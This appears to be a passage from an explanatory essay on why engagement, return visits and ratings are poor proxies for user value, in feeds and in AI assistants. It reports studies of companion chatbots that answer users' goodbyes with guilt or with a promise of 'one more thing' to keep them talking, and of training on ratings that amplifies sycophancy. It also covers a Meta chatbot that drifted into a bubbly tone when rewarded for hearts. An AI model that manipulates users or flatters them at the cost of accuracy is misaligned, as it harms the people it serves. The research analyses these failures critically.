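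This evidence varies in strength. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts, but he depended on Facebook for traffic. Political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and a Facebook spokesman said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The surveys and the analysis of comments are harder to dismiss because Facebook's own researchers produced them. They also fit two variants of Goodhart's law. Long comments may well have been a sign of friendly conversation, but outrage produces them too (causal Goodhart). Publishers and parties who noticed this had a reason to post more material that provoked outrage (adversarial Goodhart).

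MSI also affected which fixes Facebook would make. Staff found that one part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts likely to gather comments and reshares as they passed from user to user. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When a manager, Anna Stepanov, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she wrote in her memo of the meeting: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI in the name of users' well-being, but a loss of MSI was now a reason to reject a change meant to protect that well-being. The company did revise some weights: it had already cut the "angry" emoji to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff the emoji would soon count for nothing.

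### An audit of Twitter's feed

The Facebook documents don't show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from users' choices of whom to follow. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed a study of Twitter to separate the two. They recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also answered further questions about political tweets. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

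The table gives the main differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed also showed political tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Afterwards, readers felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The ranking raised every emotion the researchers asked about, including readers' happiness, which rose by 0.12.

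The last row of the table is the most relevant to choosing a proxy. Twitter's own experiments had found that its engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. But users only slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's selection. Engagement was therefore a weak but positive guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

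Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same set of about twenty tweets. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see more like it, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this *stated-preference* feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan hostility. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore make their feed calmer but more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more content from their own side.

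These results have several limitations. The ranking by stated preference was exploratory and drew on only about twenty tweets, which may have included few civil ones from political opponents. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. A study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues cite, altered people's feeds and found no significant effect on their hostility to political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The effect of a tweet on a reader's feelings may be short-lived.

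### Two selves sharing one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain how a gap between use and stated preference could arise even on a platform run only to please its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

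The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value *v* from each item it still wants, and for every item, wanted or not, it gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. But with probability *p*, the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves straight to the next one without consulting the reflective self. The paper calls *q* the content's span and *p* its moreishness.

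A session has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each costing *W*. For a user who opens the app,

- expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

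Both *q* and *p* lengthen the session, but in this formula *q* adds to the session's value and *p* subtracts from it. The numbers below use *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer span | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |

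An operator that tested either of the middle two versions against the starting point would see average session length grow from five items to nine, even though the user's benefit nearly doubles in one version and falls by 40% in the other.

If the operator keeps increasing moreishness, sessions reach 15 items, and a visit is then worth nothing to the reflective self. Any further increase makes the reflective self stop opening the app, so use drops from its highest level to zero. Until then, every test would have suggested that the product was improving. The sudden drop resembles a heavy user abruptly deleting an account.

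As content becomes more moreish, the user's benefit can rise before it falls if the content also becomes more enjoyable. Apart from moreishness, the most engaging content may fail to be the best because it has a longer span but less value per item, as with a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that one of these two differences must be present whenever the choice that maximises engagement serves the user strictly worse than another available choice. They also show that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. How well engagement works as a proxy therefore depends on the content available, so a metric suited to lectures may not suit short videos.

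### What it costs a user to steer the algorithm

Users who understand this could try to train the algorithm by ignoring items that tempt them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm looks for the items that produce the most engagement. Tempting items give the user a reward *a*, while less absorbing ones give a larger reward *b*.

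To show the algorithm what she wants, the user has to refuse a tempting item and forgo its reward. Suppose the tempting item gives her a reward of *a* at each step, the better item gives *b*, and she values each step at γ times the one before. Accepting the tempting item forever is worth *a*/(1 − γ), while refusing it once and then getting the better item forever is worth γ*b*/(1 − γ). She should refuse only if γ is greater than *a*/*b*, or equivalently if her planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is longer than *b*/(*b* − *a*) steps. She has to look more than two steps ahead if the better item's reward is 10 and the tempting item's is 5, and more than ten if they are 10 and 9. A less patient user accepts the tempting item, and the algorithm keeps serving it. This threshold applies when users like her are too few for the algorithm to serve them the better item by default.

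A small, deliberate signal makes steering easier. Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it takes effort equivalent to 0.5 units of reward. If the rewards are 10 and 9 and the tempting item holds the user's attention for twice as long, the required horizon falls from ten steps to six. She can show her preference through the button and still get some of the reward from the tempting item. The Knight Institute had made a similar point about Twitter's formula, which weighted negative feedback so heavily that users could improve their feeds by spending some time giving it.

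Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long educational conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer. A chatbot that earns more from longer conversations is therefore aligned with the student but not the engineer. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by affirming whatever they feel, while delaying real progress. Shirali did not test these examples on users. Shirali also assumes that people know which items reward them and that the algorithm has correct information about how they behave, which probably makes steering look easier than it is.

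Optimising engagement can waste value even when nobody gives in to temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform where most users prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content. Suppose a popular video is worth 2 to everyone, while a niche video is worth 10 to one user in five and nothing to the rest. If the platform can show only one, the average value is 2 either way, but a platform maximising engagement would show the popular video because everyone will watch it. If the platform shows both and lets people choose, everyone still watches something and the average value rises to 3.6. Engagement data miss this gain because they record that someone watched, but not how much more they would have valued something else. The paper proposes a policy that starts with a mix of popular and niche items to learn who likes what, and finds that a sufficiently forward-looking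 platform can get close to the best possible engagement and the best possible value at once.

### The revealed-preference objection

An economist might answer that these models underestimate how well users' choices reflect what they want. Users choose whether to open the app and whom to follow. Watching videos takes up their time, whereas a survey answer requires no sacrifice and may describe the person someone would like to be. Some evidence supports this view. Milli and colleagues recount studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that they were looking for the videos, whereas many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. The two-selves model also assumes an answer to part of the dispute. It counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, but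 a person who spends an evening on silly videos could reasonably say that the impulsive self is part of her too.

Behaviour is evidence of what people want, and the objection is a good reason to be careful about overruling it. But temptation and preference lead to different predictions, so an operator can collect evidence to tell them apart.

One test is to ask people after each session how worthwhile it was and compare their ratings with the session's length. Longer sessions should get better ratings if people stay because they value the content, but ratings should fall beyond a certain length if people stay because they are hooked. In the last row of the table above, the average value rises from 2 for a session of one item to about 3.7 for a session of nine, then drops to about −5.7 for a session of thirty. Without moreishness, it would keep rising by 2 with every item.

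An operator can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the model, the impulsive self causes all of the difference between intended and actual use. If people wanted five items and consumed fourteen, the nine extra imply a moreishness of 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this regretted use, because people who avoid the platform have none.

Decisions people make away from the feed are also informative, because temptation affects them less. Longer sessions suggest temptation if fewer people are choosing to visit. So does a large drop in use when the app inserts breaks, if people say they are better off with the breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people agreed to stay off social media and did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the time they usually spent on it measured how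 much they valued it.

Each of these tests relies partly on what people say, and the stated-preference feed on Twitter showed that such answers have their own biases. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) argues that the designer must first decide what counts as value, and then check whether a measure captures it. Surveys also produce far less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to find out where engagement can be trusted. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to raise satisfaction, the operator can keep optimising engagement for that kind of content. If they tend to lower it, the operator should rely on engagement less.

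## Session length and return visits in AI assistants

Operators of AI assistants log engagement, as operators of feeds do, but it is harder to interpret in an assistant. A viewer who plays another video has at least chosen to watch it, but another message to an assistant may be a repeated request for something the last answer should have included.

### How worse answers lengthen conversations

Suppose each answer solves the user's problem with probability *p*, regardless of what came before. Users leave once they have a solution. After a failed answer, they give up with probability 0.2 and otherwise ask again. A conversation therefore continues past any turn with probability 0.8(1 − *p*), the chance that the answer fails and the user persists. The chance of reaching the second turn is 0.8(1 − *p*), the chance of reaching the third is the square of that, and so on. Adding these chances to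 the first turn, which always happens, gives the average number of turns *T*. Each turn succeeds with probability *p*, so the share of users who eventually succeed, *S*, is *p* times *T*:

- *T* = 1/(1 − 0.8(1 − *p*))
- *S* = *p*/(1 − 0.8(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 0.8, the average is 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19 turns, and 0.8/0.84 ≈ 95% of users succeed. When *p* is 0.5, the average is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 turns, and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 83% succeed.

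| Chance that an answer works | Average turns | Users who eventually succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 56% |
| 0 | 5.00 | 0% |

In an A/B test of the first two versions, the worse one would get 40% more messages per user, even though more than three times as many of its users leave without a solution. The assistant that never gives a working answer has the longest conversations.

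The operator can't fix this by aiming for short conversations instead, because bad answers may also make people give up sooner. If users of the version with *p* at 0.5 gave up after 68% of failures instead of 20%, they would average 1.19 turns, the same as users of the good version, but only about 60% of them would succeed.

Some users, like Shirali's student, want long conversations, but even then longer is better only up to a point. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a social chatbot whose ratings rose with the number of turns and then fell, perhaps because users exhausted its limited content. An earlier analysis of bots in the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational systems, had found that longer conversations got better ratings across all the bots.

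### The Bing bug

Microsoft had the same problem with its search engine, Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more adverts, which looked relevant by comparison.

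Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all search queries and its revenue per search. The bug improved short-term measures of both, and Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company relying on such measures would deliberately make its search results worse. They expected customers to move to competitors over time, but an experiment lasting a few weeks would end before most of those customers had left.

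To find a better measure, they split the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling or fall because they are giving up, so Kohavi and colleagues wanted it to fall only if people were still completing their tasks. The remaining measure was sessions per user, which Bing made a key component of its criterion for judging experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

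Splitting total queries per user into queries per session and sessions per user can reveal a problem that the total hides. For example, if a bug raised queries per session from 2 to 2.3 and lowered sessions per user from 10 to 9.6, total queries per user would rise from 20 to about 22 even though people were visiting less.

Sessions per user can rise when a search fails, because someone who abandons a search at noon and tries again at one o'clock adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

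### Good abandonment

A missing click is as ambiguous as an extra query. Search engineers use the term *good abandonment* when a user leaves without clicking because the results page answered the question. For example, a person who searches for the time in Tokyo can read it at the top of the page. The log records a query with no click, just as it does for someone who found nothing useful. A search engine optimised for clicks would count a page that answered the question as a failure, and could raise its score by putting the answer behind a link.

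Most successful sessions with an assistant end without further action from the user, because the answer is in the conversation. For example, a traveller who reads a correct account of the refund rules may have no reason to click on a source or reply.

In the retry model, the length of a single conversation gives no information about whether the user got an answer. Each turn ends the conversation in success with probability *p*, or with the user giving up with probability 0.2(1 − *p*). The ratio between the two never changes, so a one-turn conversation is exactly as likely to have succeeded as a five-turn one. Average length across conversations does give some information about the assistant. In real conversations, individual length will be somewhat more informative about success, since hard questions probably take more turns and also fail more often.

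### Chai Research and the reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research used engagement to choose what its chatbots would say. Its app offers bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is now outdated. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and be more likely to return.

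Irvine and colleagues used the app's logs to train small reward models to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a reply and whether the user would press a button to have the bot try again. The chatbot then used best-of-*n* sampling, writing four drafts of each reply and sending the one with the highest score. A thirty-day A/B test compared three versions of the chatbot, each with a different reward model, with a version that had none.

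| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention here is the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation, with margins of error of about 4.5 points. Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users did not reject hardly lengthened conversations, yet it produced about twice the gain in retention. Conversation length would therefore have been a poor way to judge these versions, even for a company that cared only about keeping its users.

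The experiment covers one entertainment app, and the paper appeared with placeholders in place of a few figures. It has no separate measure of whether the users who stayed were better off. Conversation length also depended on more than the quality of the replies, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions on Microsoft's Zo chatbot had fewer sessions than average, while the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and people who like long chats may differ in many other ways from people who like frequent ones.

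### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Chai's simplest label counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it at all. A reply could earn that label by making it awkward for the user to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for such replies in six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support.

Users of companion apps often say goodbye before leaving. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. To test the apps' responses, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then send a goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies and found manipulation in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai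 and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

The audit can't show why the apps did this. A company might have written the behaviour into the app's instructions, training that rewarded engagement might have produced it, or the underlying model might have picked it up from fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its researchers had openly optimised engagement, so the incentive alone does not predict how often the behaviour occurs.

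De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults in the United States chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built and then send it a goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the averages from both experiments.

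| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that it is too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, so all of them would score better on session length. Statistical analysis linked the extra use to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user had repeated the wish to leave. Many people were being polite, including one who told the companion to take care of itself.

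Promising the user one more thing is the most effective way to prolong a session, and also the hardest to detect through later behaviour. It did not raise people's stated intention to quit, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, and left expected enjoyment unchanged. An operator that checked return visits as well as session length might reject the message that grabs the user by the arm, which annoys people, but still launch the one that promises something more.

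The study's participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, and an intention to quit a fictional app is weak evidence of what people would do with a real one. The study also excluded general-purpose assistants, so it does not show that ChatGPT or its competitors behave this way.

### Returns after success and after failure

Return visits avoid some of these problems because an assistant cannot prolong a session that has not begun. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so visits are better evidence of value than session length.

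In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI similarly justified tracking return visits by saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also argued that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and subscribe.

Whether returns show usefulness depends on who comes back. Let *a* be the chance that a user who succeeded returns within some period, and *b* the chance for a user who failed. The return rate is then

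return rate = *Sa* + (1 − *S*)*b*

where *S* is again the share who succeeded. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, because people with an unsolved problem have more reason to try again soon. When *S* falls from 95% to 83%, as in the retry example, the return rate rises from 41% to 43%. An operator running an A/B test would see a clear improvement. If *b* were 0.2 instead, the return rate would fall from 39% to 37%, and the metric would point the right way.

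The return rate tracks success only when people who succeeded are more likely to return than people who failed. This is less likely to hold over a few hours, when people who failed may return because their problem is still pressing, than over several months, when disappointed users have had time to go elsewhere.

### Meta's system for predicting engagement

Researchers at Meta wanted to predict how a change to an assistant would affect engagement before testing it on users, because each A/B test takes seven days and there are more candidate changes than test slots. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, September 2026) audits the system they built. The system starts with a label that records whether a user begins a new session within six hours of the last one ending. The researchers trained a language model as a classifier to read a conversation and the assistant's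 answer and score how likely such a return is.

Each candidate version of the assistant then answers the same suite of 4,832 cases, which Meta built from past conversations. The classifier scores the answers, and the system calculates the difference between the candidate's average score and that of the control, the version it would be tested against. For its suites, Meta had a language model pick the turns where the quality of the answer would most affect the user's progress, since greetings and trivial requests do little to distinguish a strong assistant from a weak one.

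A calibration formula, fitted to earlier A/B tests, converts the difference in scores into a predicted effect on engagement. The formula is a weighted sum of four quantities available before the test, including the classifier's score difference and whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability than the control. Li and colleagues withhold the other two from the main text, though the supplement mentions features for formatting density and the number of tokens in the answers. The formula predicts effects on a three-day scale, but they checked its predictions against engagement over seven days, so the check tests the direction of an effect but not its size.

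The audit covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. Its main test uses 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after Meta froze the formula. The system predicts an effect only when its uncertainty interval excludes zero, and a prediction counts as correct only if the A/B test also found a clear effect in the same direction.

| 113 later contrasts | Classifier alone | Full formula |
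|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct calls | 24 | 58 |
| Calls in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of calls that were correct and the share of real effects that were detected. The A/B tests found 68 clear effects. The full formula made 75 calls, of which 58 were correct, so its rates are 58/75 (77%) and 58/68 (85%), and its F1 is 81.1%.

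Most of the improvement comes from comparisons between models of different tiers. The classifier got the direction wrong in 31 of these 35 comparisons and in none of the others, and the formula raised F1 on them from 3.0% to 97.1%. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 was 63.0% for the classifier and 66.7% for the formula, a difference that could be zero. Meta uses the system to choose among training checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) and system prompts (standing instructions to the model). These choices mostly involve versions in the same tier, where the case for the added complexity is weakest.

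The classifier's failure resembles extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy stops working at unusual values. In the oldest group of experiments, the classifier predicted the direction correctly in 57 of its 64 comparisons between tiers. In a later batch of 90 contrasts, it predicted higher engagement in all 22 comparisons between tiers, but engagement fell in every one. Those 22 scores were all above 0.43, whereas about nine in ten of the older scores were below 0.17. Most of the few high scores in the older data had also predicted the wrong direction. One possible reason is that a return within six hours often means something different from engagement over a week, but the audit did not test the label separately.

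The 81.1% also needs qualification. Meta computed every prediction before the corresponding experiment, but the researchers chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after seeing the results. The 113 contrasts are not independent tests, because those from the same experiment often share a control. Giving each of the eight experiments equal weight lowers the F1 to 63.0%.

On a separate set of 157 contrasts, the formula reached 72.4%, against 46.7% for the best of five other evaluators used at Meta, including language models acting as judges. If any of those judges measure answer quality well, quality and engagement must often diverge. The audit does not test how well they measure quality, so they may just be poor judges.

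Li and colleagues write, "The optimization target is not user welfare." They warn that tuning an assistant to the score could reward needlessly long interactions, and that the six-hour label doesn't distinguish users who return because the answer helped from those who return because it didn't. They therefore use the system only to decide which candidates get an A/B test, and base launch decisions on the tests and human review. That restriction is sensible, but the A/B tests in the audit also measure engagement, so even a surrogate that predicted their results perfectly would not measure user welfare.

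### Heavy use and well-being

Researchers have to measure people's well-being separately to learn whether more use is good for them. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises two studies that tried to do this, one observational and one randomised.

The observational study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement in over 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations contained no such signs. The signs were common only among a small group of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

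Harm concentrated in a few users is hard to see in an A/B test. Suppose a change lowers the well-being of one user in a hundred by half a standard deviation and affects nobody else. The average falls by 0.005 standard deviations, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.014 between two groups of 10,000. The affected users might even raise the average number of messages, if they are the ones who talk to the assistant most.

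In the randomised trial, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned features such as text or voice, the personality of the voice and the type of conversation, so comparisons between these features can support causal claims. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text, so making an assistant more pleasant to talk to is not harmful in itself, at least over four weeks.

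The finding most relevant to engagement metrics is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes. Outcomes were also worse for people with a stronger tendency towards attachment and those who saw the chatbot as a potential friend. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab say the study's design cannot establish what caused these correlations. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

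Some results mix experimental and correlational evidence. Voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse well-being with prolonged daily use. The researchers assigned the voice, but users chose how long to use it, so the link between prolonged use and worse well-being is not an experimental result. The same applies to the finding that personal conversations were associated with less emotional dependence at moderate use, and non-personal conversations with more, especially among heavy users.

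*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the paper on the trial, states that high usage alone cannot explain the psychosocial outcomes. Operators should not treat heavy use as a sign of either harm or benefit. Both studies covered only adults in the United States and conversations in English, relied partly on self-reports, and had not been peer reviewed when the summary appeared.

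### When a return visit shows that an assistant was useful

OpenAI's interpretation of return visits is most convincing when a user comes back with a new problem after finding out how well the last answer worked. If a programmer's code runs correctly on Monday and she brings a different bug on Thursday, she has tested the assistant and chosen it again. Her choice is stronger evidence if she could easily have used a competitor.

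A quick return to the same subject is more likely to mean that the problem remains. The text of the conversation can help identify these cases, but the subject alone isn't enough. For example, a traveller may return to ask about refunds because the airline turned her down or because she wants help with a second claim.

Users may also return because they wrongly believe that an assistant helped. Someone who asks about a medical result or a tax rule often can't tell a good answer from a plausible one, and may never learn which they got. Flattery has a similar effect, and OpenAI looked at usage patterns when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update but didn't detect the problem. Bing's argument that satisfied users come back more often applies equally to users who are mistakenly satisfied.

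Habit and dependence are harder to distinguish from value, because a useful tool also becomes a habit. A person who opens an assistant every morning may be planning her day well or filling an idle minute. Her return suggests habit if she would not miss the assistant when it was unavailable, and dependence if she feels unable to manage without it or keeps returning although she would rather use it less. The number of visits is the same in each case, so an operator would have to ask her or see what happens when something interrupts her routine. OpenAI could look at how users respond to the break reminders for long sessions, which it introduced on the day it published its statement.

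Not returning is also a poor sign of failure. A traveller may fly only once a year, and if she gets a complete answer to her question, she has no reason to come back. OpenAI's point that less time can mean a better product also applies to visits. An assistant that books an appointment, checks the confirmation and adds it to the calendar in one session will have fewer visits than one that needs three attempts.

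OpenAI's claim is reasonable when applied to many users over a long period, if they can judge the answers and have alternatives. It is too strong for a single user or a short A/B test. The subscription argument has the same limits. Paying is a more deliberate choice than opening an app, but people also pay for things they depend on and would rather give up.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a looser measure. It reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, based on a sample of 0.1% of users with recent accounts, and presents this as deeper use. In the retry model, a fall in *p* from 0.8 to 0.45 would produce the same rise. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT's answers got that much worse, and OpenAI also found that people had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried, so growing usefulness is the likelier explanation. But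 the count of task types is cumulative, so it can't fall even if someone tries a new kind of task once, gets a poor answer and never uses ChatGPT for it again.

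## Thumbs-up ratings and preference votes

A rating is a more direct sign of what users think than a return visit, because it records that someone liked a particular answer. But people like praise and agreement, so a model trained on their ratings can drift into *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### From a rating to a reward

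Developers collect opinions of answers in two main forms. In a *preference vote*, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Companies often pay annotators to vote under written guidelines, and users of public sites such as Chatbot Arena vote too. In a *binary rating*, the person who asked the question gives one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing an alternative.

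Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a widely used way of turning votes into a reward, the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model gives every answer a score. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

chance = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*))

Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the votes as closely as possible. If 73% of voters prefer A to B, A's score should be about 1 point higher than B's. The gap is the same whether they preferred A for its accuracy or for its warmth.

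Binary ratings need a different method because there is no pair of replies to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love reaction", a heart emoji that people can leave on replies from its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers labelled a million replies 1 if they had a heart and 0 if not. They then trained a classifier to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and used that predicted chance as the reward.

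Meta combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, both fitted to annotators' votes. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions of a model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. In an A/B test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Pushing too hard for hearts also produced a model that kept ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the model had probably learned to imitate the end of one.

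### Who rates, when, and what they can check

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people were bonding with the AI. A small group of conversations can therefore supply most of the training signal. For example, if personal chats make up 10% of 100,000 messages and receive hearts 0.8% of the time, while other messages receive them 0.03% of the time, personal chats supply 80 of the 107 hearts. A reward model fitted to those hearts mostly predicts what pleases people in personal chats, but training also applies it to unrelated requests, such as questions about airline refunds.

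The labels also count silence as a lack of approval, even when the user left satisfied. This particularly affects refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them, even correct ones. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

People usually rate an answer immediately, as the traveller did, but a rating collected after they had acted on the answer would be more informative. When they can't check an answer, they may judge it by its tone and apparent thoroughness, and a list of citations can sway them whether or not the sources support the answer.

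Shapira and colleagues suggest that people favour answers that match their own beliefs, so a user with a misconception will tend to reward an assistant for repeating it. They conjecture that models trained on ratings from the person who wrote the prompt are more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent annotators. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### How training enlarges a small bias

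A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Training then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and 55% of voters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then scores about 0.2 higher than correction. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, the results are as follows.

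| Strength of optimisation, β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

If 55% of voters preferred the correction instead, the same training at β = 10 would reduce agreement to about 3%. Optimisation amplifies the majority preference in the votes, so its effect on sycophancy depends on how often people prefer agreement.

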